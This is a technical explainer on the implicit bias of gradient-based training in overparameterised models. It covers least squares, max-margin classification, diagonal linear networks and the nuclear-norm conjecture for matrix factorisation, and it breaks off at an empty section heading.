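# Which solutions overparameterised models select: implicit bias in matrix factorisation, normalised models, deep linear networks and two-layer networks

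## What does it mean for training to select a solution?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until it reproduces a set of examples. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so infinitely many parameter settings usually reproduce the examples exactly. Such a model is called overparameterised, and each setting that fits every example exactly is called an interpolating solution. Interpolating solutions agree on the training data but may disagree on other inputs, and training ends at one of them. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to end at particular solutions even though the training objective contains no term that favours them.

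A network that fits its training data perfectly can predict new data well or no better than chance. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images in ten classes. Without data augmentation and weight decay, two common methods for reducing overfitting, the network correctly labelled every training image and 85.75% of new images. When the researchers gave the training images random labels, the same network again reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 9.78% on new images, about the same as guessing.

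### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

Take n training examples, each consisting of an input vector x_i with d entries and a target number y_i. A linear model multiplies each entry of the input by a coefficient and adds up the products, so its prediction is b·x_i, where b is the vector of coefficients. The empirical loss measures the total error on the training examples. For predicting numbers the usual choice is the squared loss,

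L(b) = ½ [(b·x_1 − y_1)² + … + (b·x_n − y_n)²],

which equals zero exactly when b fits every example.

The gradient ∇L(b) is the vector of derivatives of L with respect to the coefficients, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent starts from some b(0), the initialisation, and repeatedly steps the opposite way:

b(t+1) = b(t) − η ∇L(b(t)).

The positive number η is the step size. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth curve that solves the differential equation db/dt = −∇L(b). This limiting process is called gradient flow. Many theorems are about gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse, as Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Extending them to ordinary step sizes takes a further argument, which does not always succeed.

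### Why gradient descent from zero finds the smallest fit

Suppose d is larger than n and at least one b fits all the examples. Since n inputs cannot span all d dimensions, there is a nonzero vector z at right angles to every input, so that z·x_i = 0 for all i. Adding any multiple of z to b changes no training prediction, so there are infinitely many fits.

Differentiating the squared loss gives

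∇L(b) = (b·x_1 − y_1) x_1 + … + (b·x_n − y_n) x_n.

Each term is a number times an input, so the gradient always lies in the span of the inputs, meaning the set of all vectors that sums of multiples of x_1, …, x_n can produce. If training starts at b(0) = 0, every step adds a vector from the span, and the coefficients never leave it. Suppose now that they converge to a fit c. Then c lies in the span too. Any other fit has the form c + z with z at right angles to every input, hence also at right angles to c, and Pythagoras gives

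‖c + z‖² = ‖c‖² + ‖z‖²,

where ‖c‖ is the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. So c is strictly shorter than every other fit. Nothing in the loss rewards shortness. It comes from the starting point and from the directions in which the gradient can push.

The proof assumed that gradient descent converges. For least squares it does, provided η is less than 2 divided by the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives (a constant matrix here). *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) generalises the argument. Wherever gradient descent starts, if it drives the loss to zero, it ends at the fit nearest its starting point. The same is true if each step uses only a random subset of the examples. It is also true if the method adds momentum, a carry-over from the previous step, provided it starts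 at zero. The result also covers any other loss whose minimum for each example is at one finite prediction.

A single equation in two unknowns is enough to see all of this. Let the only training example have input (1, 2) and target 2, so that a fit must satisfy

b1 + 2 b2 = 2.

The fits form a line through (2, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient is (b1 + 2 b2 − 2) times (1, 2), so from (0, 0) the coefficients can move only along the direction (1, 2). With η = 0.1, the first three steps reach (0.2, 0.4), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.35, 0.7), each halving the remaining error, and the limit is (0.4, 0.8). The sharpness is 5, so any constant η below 0.4 leads to the same limit. With η = 0.3, the iterates alternate between the two sides of the line of fits as they converge. Gradient flow follows the straight segment (0.4, 0.8)(1 − e^(−5t)). The limit depends on the starting point. From (1, 0), training ends at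 (1.2, 0.4), the fit nearest to (1, 0).

An explicit penalty can reproduce this bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, as λ shrinks to zero, the minimiser of the squared loss plus the penalty λ‖b‖²/2 tends to the same shortest fit. This match is specific to this linear setting, and other models need a different penalty or have no simple one.

### Other measures of size

Which solution is shortest depends on how length is measured. The Euclidean norm, or l2 norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The l1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. For a power p between 0 and 1, the expression (|b1|^p + |b2|^p)^(1/p) defines a quasi-norm rather than a norm, because it can violate the triangle inequality. With p = ½, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size 4. The three measures rank the fits of b1 + 2 b2 = 2 differently.

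| Fit | l2 norm | l1 norm | quasi-norm, p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.2 | 2.33 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Gradient descent on b selects (0.4, 0.8), while the fit with the smallest l1 norm is (0, 1). The l1 norm tends to favour sparse vectors, which have many zeros. The quasi-norm favours them more strongly, and even ranks (2, 0) ahead of (0.4, 0.8). Writing each coefficient as a product of weights and starting those weights near zero moves the endpoint of gradient descent towards (0, 1) without changing the data or the loss.

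When the unknown is a matrix, its singular values play the role that the entries play for a vector. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix multiplied by its own transpose, and for a diagonal matrix they are the absolute values of the diagonal entries. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which is also the number of linearly independent rows. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The 2×2 identity matrix has singular values 1 and 1, so its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm is 2. The 2×2 matrix filled with ones has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is 1 and its nuclear norm is also 2. A preference for low rank therefore favours the second matrix, while a preference for small nuclear norm favours neither.

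### Logistic loss has no finite minimum on separable data

In classification the targets are labels, +1 or −1, and a linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x, so doubling w doesn't change any prediction. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly, meaning y_i (w·x_i) > 0 for all i. The usual loss is the logistic loss, the sum over the examples of log(1 + e^(−m)) with m = y_i (w·x_i).

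This function of m falls as m grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.313 at m = 1, 0.127 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. If w separates the data, 2w has a lower loss, and 10w has a lower loss than 2w. No finite w can be a minimum, even one that misclassifies some examples, because a small move in any separating direction raises every m and so lowers the loss. Gradient descent with a suitably small step drives the loss towards zero, so the length of w must grow without bound. The weights therefore have no limit, but their direction w/‖w‖ may have one, and that limit is worth knowing because predictions depend only on the direction.

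We can compare directions by their margin, the smallest value of y_i (w·x_i) over the training set after scaling w to length 1. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) have label +1, and their mirror images through the origin have label −1. The direction (1, 0) classifies all four correctly with margin 0.5. The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 has margin √2, about 1.41, the largest possible. Finding the direction with the largest margin is equivalent to finding the shortest w with y_i (w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every example, which here is w = (0.5, 0.5). This problem is the classical support vector machine without an intercept.

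Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to this direction. Their 2018 conference version covered almost all separable datasets, and the extended version covers all of them. The theorem requires a smooth loss that decreases to zero with an exponential tail, meaning that its slope decays like e^(−m), as that of the logistic loss does. It also requires a constant step size below a threshold that depends on the data and the smoothness of the loss. Under these conditions, neither the step size nor the starting point affects the limiting direction, whereas in least squares the starting point has a permanent effect. The weights w(t) equal ŵ log t plus a remainder, where ŵ is the shortest vector just described, and for almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded.

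This happens because the examples with the smallest m, the support vectors, come to dominate the gradient. Each example contributes its input times its label, with a weight close to e^(−m) when m is large. Once w is long, an example with m = 10 has about 22,000 times the weight of one with m = 20. The direction of w therefore becomes a combination of the support vectors with non-negative coefficients. In the four-point example, ŵ = 0.25 (0.5, 1.5) + 0.25 (1.5, 0.5).

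Such a combination meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and a point that meets them is called a KKT point. For minimising a function under inequality constraints, the conditions require that the point satisfy the constraints and that the function's gradient there be a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality. In the linear margin problem the only KKT point is the optimum, but in general a KKT point need not be optimal. For example, the minimum of u² + v² subject to 4u² + v² ≥ 4 is 1, attained at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The point (0, 2), where the value is 4, also meets the conditions, since both gradients there equal (0, 4). It is not even a local minimum, because moving along the boundary in either direction lowers the value. This matters for nonlinear networks, where the general theorems guarantee only a KKT point of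 a margin problem.

### How slowly the direction settles

With one example, x = 1 and y = 1, and the simpler loss e^(−w), gradient flow obeys dw/dt = e^(−w). If w starts at zero, then w = log(1 + t) and the loss is 1/(1 + t). The same rates hold in general: the loss falls like 1/t and the length of w grows like log t. An error of fixed size perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction shrinks relative to that length, so the distance between w/‖w‖ and the maximum-margin direction falls like 1/log t for almost every dataset. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in direction. Soudry and colleagues gave a construction showing that these rates are tight, apart from possible log log t factors.

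Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, later proved that for the exponential loss, the weights roughly align with the maximum-margin direction much earlier than the 1/log t rate suggests. With inputs of length at most 1 and margin γ, this fast phase typically raises the cosine of the angle between the weights and that direction to about √γ. For γ = 0.25, that is an angle of 60 degrees, still far from the limit of zero. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) lists extensions of the 2018 theorem, including to non-separable data and stochastic gradients.

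Two other results show how much a finite run can differ from the limit. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, studied steps too large for the loss to fall steadily. They found that the direction of w tends to the maximum-margin direction, but components perpendicular to it can persist at any finite time. The choice of optimiser can also affect which margin is maximised. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately and includes a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. For small ε and shrinking steps, Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, gave conditions under which Adam first nearly maximises a margin that measures w by its largest entry, and approaches the maximum Euclidean margin only much later.

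### Fitting, selecting and predicting

Whether training fits the data is a question about optimisation. Selection results often assume that it does, as the least-squares proof did when it assumed convergence. This assumption is easy to check for a linear model with squared loss, but for models built from products of weights, checking it can be harder than finding which fit training selects. The two theorems above address only which fit is selected. Whether that fit predicts well is a separate question that depends on facts about the world not included in either theorem.

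In the toy equation, whether the selected fit predicts well depends on the true coefficients. If they are (0, 1), the selected fit (0.4, 0.8) predicts 0.4 for the new input (1, 0), where the correct value is 0, and the fit of smallest l1 norm would have been right. If they are (0.4, 0.8), the selected fit is right and the fit of smallest l1 norm is wrong. The "no free lunch" theorem generalises this observation. For yes-or-no labels, *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) states that every learning rule does little better than guessing on some source of data for which an errorless predictor exists, unless the rule's sample covers a good part of all possible inputs.

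For linear models, Vardi treats a small norm or a large margin as evidence of good prediction, based on standard bounds on the error of predictors with either property. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) are more sceptical in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They argue that classical theory links good prediction to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and they know of no theorem that links it to the simplicity of the individual model that training returns. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a margin bound is informative only when the margin is large enough given the number of examples, and gradient descent finds the largest margin the data allow, which may be very small.

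## Which coefficients does squared-loss training select when each is a product of weights?

Gradient descent on the two coefficients of b1 + 2 b2 = 2, started from zero, ends at the shortest fit, (0.4, 0.8). Suppose now that each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights,

b_j = u_j² − v_j²,

and that gradient descent adjusts the weights u_j and v_j instead. The data, the loss and the set of available predictors stay the same, but training can end at a different fit. Which one depends on α, the common starting value of all the weights, known as the initialisation scale.

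This model is the simplest diagonal linear network, a linear model in which each coefficient is a product, or a difference of products, of trainable weights. The subtracted square allows negative coefficients and lets training start at b = 0 with nonzero weights. Training that started with all weights at zero would stay there, because that point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss.

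### Solving the gradient flow

Write g_j for the derivative of the squared loss with respect to b_j. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the weights obeys

du_j/dt = −2 u_j g_j and dv_j/dt = 2 v_j g_j.

Each weight grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials. If G_j(t) is the integral of g_j from time 0 to t, then

u_j = α e^(−2G_j) and v_j = α e^(2G_j).

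Squaring and subtracting gives b_j = α² (e^(−4G_j) − e^(4G_j)). With ν_j = −4G_j this becomes

b_j = 2α² sinh(ν_j), where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2.

The gradient g is always a linear combination of the inputs x_1, …, x_n, and so is its integral. The vector ν therefore lies in the span of the inputs. In the plain linear model, b itself lay in that span, but here b is a stretched version of ν.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, turned this formula into a minimisation problem. Inverting it gives ν_j = arcsinh(b_j/(2α²)), and they looked for a function, the potential, whose gradient is this expression. Integrating each entry yields

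Q_α(b) = α² [q(b_1/α²) + … + q(b_d/α²)], with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

Because arcsinh is increasing, Q_α is strictly convex, which means that its graph lies strictly above each of its tangent planes. Suppose gradient flow converges to a fit c. Any other fit is c + z with z at right angles to every input, hence also at right angles to ν, and convexity gives

Q_α(c + z) > Q_α(c) + ν·z = Q_α(c).

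So c is the unique fit that minimises Q_α. The theorem holds for every positive α but assumes that the flow converges to a fit. This assumption is unnecessary for the version without v_j, whose coefficients cannot be negative. For that version, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) prove in *Compressive Sensing* that gradient flow from equal positive weights converges to a non-negative fit if one exists.

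For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4. When α is large, every b_j/α² is small and Q_α is nearly proportional to the sum of squared coefficients, so training selects the fit of smallest l2 norm. When α is small, the other end of the curve matters. There Q_α(b) is approximately the sum over j of

|b_j| (log(1/α²) + log|b_j| − 1).

Dividing by log(1/α²) leaves the l1 norm plus a correction that shrinks only as fast as 1/log(1/α²).

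In the toy equation, ν must be a multiple of (1, 2). If ν = (s, 2s), the fit condition becomes sinh(s) + 2 sinh(2s) = 1/α². Solving it numerically gives these endpoints.

| α | Selected fit | l1 norm | Final u_2 divided by its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 1.200 | 1.002 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 1.197 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 1.048 | 9.8 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 1.005 | 99.8 |

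Fits with a small l1 norm are often sparse, but not always. With the single equation b1 + b2 = 1, all non-negative fits have l1 norm 1, and by symmetry training ends at (0.5, 0.5) for every α. When several fits share the smallest l1 norm, the correction term favours spreading the total over several coefficients. *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (2023) proves that, for small enough α, gradient flow comes arbitrarily close to one particular minimiser even when there are many.

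When each coefficient is a product of weights, gradient flow does not generally find the fit whose weights lie nearest to their starting values, although it does for a plain linear model. Woodworth and colleagues derived the penalty on the coefficients that minimising this distance would imply. It has the same two limits as Q_α, but it is a different function and approaches the l1 norm at a polynomial rate in α, much faster than Q_α does.

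### The lazy and rich regimes

The last column of the table shows two kinds of training. At α = 10 the weights hardly move relative to their size, and at α = 0.01 one of them grows a hundredfold. To see why this changes the endpoint, differentiate b_j directly. Since u_j v_j stays equal to α², we get

db_j/dt = −4 (u_j² + v_j²) g_j = −4 √(b_j² + 4α⁴) g_j.

If α is large, the square root stays close to 2α² for every coefficient, so the flow is ordinary gradient flow on b, run 8α² times as fast, and ends at the shortest fit. This is the lazy or kernel regime, in which a model trained from a large initialisation behaves like a linear model around its starting point.

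If α is small, a coefficient near zero moves very slowly and one that has already grown moves quickly. In the toy equation, b2 has twice the gradient of b1, so its weight u_2 grows at twice the exponential rate, and b1 is still small when b2 has fitted the target. This is the rich regime, in which the weights change greatly relative to their starting values. The equation is an instance of mirror flow, which is gradient flow that measures distance with a potential instead of the Euclidean norm. A later section covers which other models have such a potential.

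The two regimes also appear in networks without such a formula. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after multiplying the standard random starting weights by α. They used stochastic gradient descent and the cross-entropy loss, the many-class form of the logistic loss. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy. The error on new digits was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer over a random hidden layer gave 2.7%, so the lazy networks gained little from training their hidden layers. The standard scale, α = 1, lay just outside the lazy regime.

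### How small α must be

In the toy equation, b1 is roughly equal to α once α is small, so α = 0.01 is small enough to bring training close to the fit of smallest l1 norm, (0, 1). Other data can require a much smaller α. The equation b1 + 1.1 b2 = 1.1 has the same smallest-norm fit, but training selects about (0.318, 0.711) at α = 0.01 and (0.076, 0.931) even at α = 10⁻⁶. The two inputs are almost equally useful in this equation, so the weights that multiply to give b1 grow nearly as fast as those that give b2.

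The vector (0.318, 0.711) is far from (0, 1), although its l1 norm of 1.03 is only 3% above the minimum. General theorems bound the norm, which bounds the distance from the true vector only if the inputs satisfy a further condition. Chou and colleagues use the stable null space property, which requires that in every vector orthogonal to all the inputs, any s entries have a total absolute value of at most ρ times that of the remaining entries, with ρ below 1. If the true vector has at most s nonzero entries and generates the data without noise, its l1 distance from the selected fit is at most (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the excess l1 norm. The proof uses the property only for the positions where the true vector is nonzero, which is just the second position if the true vector is (0, 1). In the original toy equation, the vectors orthogonal to the input are the multiples of (2, −1), so ρ = 1/2 and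 the factor is 3. In the modified equation, they are the multiples of (1.1, −1), so ρ = 1/1.1 and the factor is 21.

For the norm itself, Chou and colleagues give an explicit bound. Let d be the number of coefficients and Q the smallest l1 norm of any fit. If α is small enough that the starting coefficients have an l1 norm below Q, the relative excess over Q is at most

log d / log(Q/(dα²)).

They state it for non-negative coefficients and say that it essentially carries over to the signed model. With d = 1,000 and Q = √5, this bound guarantees an excess of at most 10% when α is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ or smaller. The condition that Woodworth and colleagues proved sufficient in 2020 is far stricter and would require α of about 10⁻¹⁹⁴². They also showed that α must be small for the potential to match the l1 norm on all vectors at once. With d = 1,000 and a 10% tolerance, the potential fails to match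 it for any α above about 3 × 10⁻⁵. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) establishes sharp upper and lower bounds on the error as α shrinks.

Depth changes these numbers drastically. A diagonal network of depth D has coefficients b_j = u_j^D − v_j^D. Woodworth and colleagues proved that when all weights start at α and gradient flow reaches a fit, the limits are the same at every depth D ≥ 2: the smallest l1 norm as α goes to 0 and the smallest l2 norm as α grows. They found the first limit surprising, because explicitly penalising the squared weights would favour the quasi-norm with p = 2/D, which changes with depth. (With the logistic loss depth does affect the limit, as the section on linear networks explains.)

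What changes under squared loss is the speed of approach. At depth three the flow is du_j/dt = −3 u_j² g_j, and its solution is

1/u_j = 1/α − k_j,

where k is again a combination of the inputs. In the toy equation k_2 = 2k_1. For u_2 to reach 1, k_2 must come close to 1/α, which leaves k_1 near 1/(2α) and u_1 near 2α. So b1 is only about 8α³. At α = 0.1 the selected fit is (0.006, 0.997), compared with (0.097, 0.952) at depth two. In the example with d = 1,000, the depth-three bound of Chou and colleagues guarantees 10% accuracy once α is about 0.009.

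Small weights also take time to grow. If g_j stayed constant, a weight would need time log(1/α)/(2|g_j|) to grow from α to 1 at depth two, and (1/α − 1)/(3|g_j|) at depth three. For the two values of α just given, that is about 19/|g_j| and 37/|g_j|. The tiny α at depth two therefore delays growth less than its size suggests, and the deeper network is not faster at the same guaranteed accuracy. A small α also slows final convergence. In the setting of *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025), the theoretical convergence rate rises steadily with α, so solutions closer to the l1 minimum take longer to reach.

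The results above are for gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the small-α result to gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent at any depth. *Mind the Drift* (2026) describes the bias at finite step sizes in terms of an "effective" initialisation that depends on the training path.

### Sparse regression

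Whether the l1 solution predicts better than the l2 solution depends on the true coefficients. Woodworth and colleagues chose a problem with sparse coefficients, which favours the l1 solution. They drew N inputs with independent standard Gaussian entries, generated targets using r nonzero coefficients, each equal to 1/√r, and added noise of variance 0.01 to the targets. The fit of smallest l1 norm predicts well once N is of order r log d, whereas the fit of smallest l2 norm needs N of order d.

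With d = 1,000, N = 100 and r = 5, the shortest fit is nearly useless. Apart from noise, it is the projection of the true vector onto the span of 100 random directions, which keeps on average a tenth of that vector's squared length. Its mean squared error is about 0.9, compared with about 1 for always predicting zero.

In the experiment, the error of the gradient-flow solution fell as α decreased. For each sample size N, the researchers recorded the largest α that kept the error below 0.025. This α was extremely small near the smallest N at which the l1 solution succeeds, but much larger with slightly more data. They recommended using the largest α that still predicts well, since a smaller one makes training harder. In repeated runs at depths above two, larger values of α also sufficed.

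### Unequal starting weights

So far all weights have started at the same value. Suppose instead that both weights behind coefficient j start at α m_j, where the m_j are fixed positive numbers. Woodworth and colleagues showed that for large α, training at depth two minimises the sum of b_j²/m_j². With m = (2, 1), training on the toy equation then ends at (1, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.8). For small α, the factors m_j have no effect on the limit, which is still the fit with the smallest l1 norm.

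This holds only if the factors stay fixed as α shrinks. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) showed that if the weights of b_j start at α^(1 + h_j), the limiting penalty is a weighted l1 norm in which |b_j| has weight 1 + h_j. Starting the weights of b1 at α and those of b2 at α³ gives the penalty |b1| + 3|b2|, so training on the toy equation ends at (2, 0), the fit with the larger ordinary l1 norm.

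The two layers may also start at different sizes. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) studied coefficients of the form u₊v₊ − u₋v₋, with all four weights trained separately. They started u₊ and u₋ at u, and v₊ and v₋ at v. The solution is again a sinh, but multiplied by u² + v² instead of the tied model's 2α². Training therefore selects the same fit as a tied model with α² = (u² + v²)/2.

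The sum of squares can be large even when the product uv is tiny. With u = 1 and v = 10⁻⁶, for example, the toy equation ends at (0.379, 0.811), close to the lazy solution. Azulay and colleagues define the imbalance between the layers as s = (|v| − |u|)/(|v| + |u|) and use |uv|/(1 − s²) to separate the regimes. Reducing the product moves training towards the rich regime, but unbalancing the layers counteracts this. When they repeated the sparse-regression problem with N = 100, d = 1,000 and five nonzero coefficients, strongly unbalanced layers gave lazy or intermediate solutions, with higher error, even at very small scales.

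### Coefficients switch on one at a time

For very small α, the sinh formula also describes the path of training. A coefficient 2α² sinh(ν_j) stays negligible until |ν_j| comes close to log(1/α²), so the ratio ν_j / log(1/α²) acts as a counter for coefficient j. Each counter starts at zero and changes at a rate proportional to −g_j. When a counter reaches 1 or −1, its coefficient becomes active with that sign. Training then quickly adjusts the active coefficients to minimise the loss without changing their signs, and the new gradient sets the rates of the remaining counters.

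In July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that this description is exact in the limit of vanishing α for a broad class of diagonal networks, extending a 2023 theorem by Pesme and Flammarion. One of their examples has four coefficients and two equations:

b1 + 0.5 b2 + 0.7 b3 = 1,

0.5 b1 + b2 + 0.1 b3 + 0.7 b4 = 0.

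The counters first move at speeds (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0), so b1 switches on first and settles at 0.8, its best value while the others are zero. The third counter, already at 0.7, is the next to reach 1. The best joint fit of b1 and b3 would need a negative b1. To change sign, b1 would have to pass back through its tiny starting scale, which takes far too long, so it returns to zero and b3 settles at 1.4. Then b4 switches on with a negative sign, and training ends at (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20), the fit of smallest l1 norm, in which b1 is zero even though it switched on first. Zhao and colleagues ran gradient descent on these data from a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰, with more complicated formulas for the coefficients, and the plateaus closely matched the predicted values.

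At depth three or more, the starting direction (the fixed ratios between the starting weights) affects the result even as the scale goes to zero. In the depth-three formula, if the weights of coefficient j start at α m_j, the coefficient becomes large when k_j reaches 1/(α m_j), so tripling the starting weights cuts this threshold to a third. At depth two, the same tripling subtracts only a constant from log(1/α), which makes no difference in the limit. In the toy equation at depth three, let the weights of b1 start at 3α and those of b2 at α. Since k_2 is only twice k_1, b1 becomes large first, and training ends at (2, 0) however small α is.

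Zhao and colleagues proved that the limiting fit minimises a modified l1 norm, the sum of t_j⁺ b_j over the positive coefficients and t_j⁻ |b_j| over the negative ones. The weights t_j⁺ and t_j⁻ are the distances that coefficient j must cover to switch on with a positive or negative sign. At depth three or more, they are integrals that depend on the starting direction. For general two-layer models, they depend on the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of b_j at zero. For an ordinary product of two weights, they all equal 1, which gives the plain l1 norm. The theorem requires gradient flow and data for which no two coefficients switch on at the same moment. At depth three or more, it also requires each coefficient to have only one starting weight of smallest absolute value.

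Minimising the modified norm still favours sparse solutions, but the nonzero coefficients can be on different inputs. In the four-coefficient example, halving the weight on |b1| moves the minimum from (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20) to (1, 0, 0, −0.71).

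## Does matrix factorisation minimise the nuclear norm or the rank?

A product of two matrices trained from small initial values selects the fit of smallest nuclear norm in some cases, but does not always do so, as a 4 × 4 counterexample shows. The nuclear norm was a natural guess because it is the matrix counterpart of the l1 norm, and products of weights trained from small initial values select the vector of smallest l1 norm.

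Matrix sensing means finding an n × n matrix X from m linear measurements ⟨A_i, X⟩ = y_i, where each A_i is a known matrix and ⟨A_i, X⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement gives one entry of X. For example, rows might stand for viewers, columns for films and the known entries for ratings. With fewer measurements than free entries, infinitely many matrices can fit the measurements.

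Suppose for now that X is positive semidefinite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Its nuclear norm is then its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Every such matrix can be written as X = UUᵀ, where U is n × n and Uᵀ is its transpose, so training the entries of U puts no limit on the rank. The loss is

L(U) = ½ f(UUᵀ), with f(X) = ½ [(⟨A_1, X⟩ − y_1)² + … + (⟨A_m, X⟩ − y_m)²].

The gradient of f is G = r_1 A_1 + … + r_m A_m, where r_i = ⟨A_i, X⟩ − y_i is the error on measurement i. Gradient flow on U gives

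dU/dt = −GU and dX/dt = −(GX + XG).

In this section, α multiplies the starting matrix X(0), so the weights in U start at size √α. Zhao notes that if all the matrices are diagonal, the problem reduces to the earlier model with squared weights, and the nuclear norm becomes the l1 norm of the diagonal.

### The 2017 conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) considered the matrix that gradient flow converges to when it starts from αX_0, where X_0 has full rank. They conjectured that if this matrix approaches a limit as α shrinks to zero, and the limit fits the measurements, then the limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that fit them.

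They based the conjecture on simulations. In one, they took 300 random measurements of a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2. Symmetric matrices of this size have 1,275 free entries, but gradient descent on a full 50 × 50 matrix U, starting near zero and taking small steps, still reconstructed the true matrix well. Gradient descent on X itself also fitted the measurements but reconstructed the matrix poorly. With only 25 measurements, too few for reconstruction, training U still led to a low nuclear norm.

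The researchers also exhaustively tested a set of small problems, using symmetric 3 × 3 matrices with four of the six free entries known. They tried ten values for each known entry in all 15 patterns of known entries, which gave 150,000 problems, and kept those with a positive semidefinite fit. From starting weights of norm 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, most runs ended close to the smallest nuclear norm, and numerical error could account for the largest deviations.

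Gunasekar and colleagues also tested real film ratings from 943 users for 1,682 films, using a product UVᵀ because the matrix is not square. Training the factors gave a nuclear norm of 8,876, about 6% above the minimum of 8,391, while gradient descent on the matrix itself gave 20,912. Some simulations also ended visibly above the minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues suggested that these gaps might have arisen because the starting weights were too large or the numerical solution was too coarse, but acknowledged that the conjecture might need weakening.

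### A proof for commuting measurements

Two matrices commute if AB = BA. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that all commute, with gradient flow starting from αI, where I is the identity matrix. The argument resembles the one for vectors. Let S be minus the integral of G over time, which is a combination of the A_i. When they commute, the flow has the solution

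X = α e^(2S).

All the matrices involved then share the same eigenvectors. Define N = 2S / log(1/α). If λ_k is an eigenvalue of X, the corresponding eigenvalue of N is

1 + log λ_k / log(1/α).

As α shrinks, this tends to 1 wherever λ_k keeps a positive limit. In the remaining directions, where λ_k tends to zero, it cannot exceed 1. Now let Y be any other positive semidefinite fit. Because N is a combination of the A_i, the value of ⟨N, Y⟩ depends only on the targets y_i, so it equals ⟨N, X⟩. Up to errors that vanish with α,

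trace Y ≥ ⟨N, Y⟩ = ⟨N, X⟩ = trace X.

The proof does not depend on how the errors r_i change over time, so any path they take to a fit leads to a solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

The measurement matrices in matrix completion usually do not commute. For example, the matrices that read entries (1,2) and (1,3) of a symmetric matrix do not. When A and B do not commute, e^A e^B generally differs from e^(A+B), so the solution is a long product of exponentials whose order matters, and it cannot be summarised by a single matrix S. Small steps along A_1, A_2, −A_1 and −A_2 in turn would cancel if A_1 and A_2 commuted. When they do not commute, the steps leave a small movement along A_1A_2 − A_2A_1, which need not be a combination of the measurement matrices. A suitably chosen sequence of errors could combine such loops to bring X close to almost any positive semidefinite matrix. Gunasekar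 and colleagues expected the actual errors to vary too smoothly for this to matter as α shrinks, and their numerical tests were consistent with this.

A different algorithm avoids the problem altogether. Wu and Rebeschini (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*, studied the update

log X(t+1) = log X(t) − η ∇f(X(t)),

where log acts on the eigenvalues of a matrix. This is mirror descent, the discrete-step form of mirror flow. Each step adds a combination of the A_i to log X, and sums do not depend on order. If some positive semidefinite matrix fits and the step size is below a threshold set by the data, the method started from αI converges to the fit that minimises

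(log(1/α) − 1) trace X + Σ λ_k log λ_k.

As α goes to zero, mirror descent selects the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, whether or not the measurements commute. When they do commute, gradient descent on U matches the mirror descent update to first order in the step size. In Wu and Rebeschini's simulations, the two methods ended at nearly the same matrix when measurements were plentiful. With few measurements, gradient descent on U reached a matrix with a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than mirror descent did.

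### Few observations separate the two hypotheses

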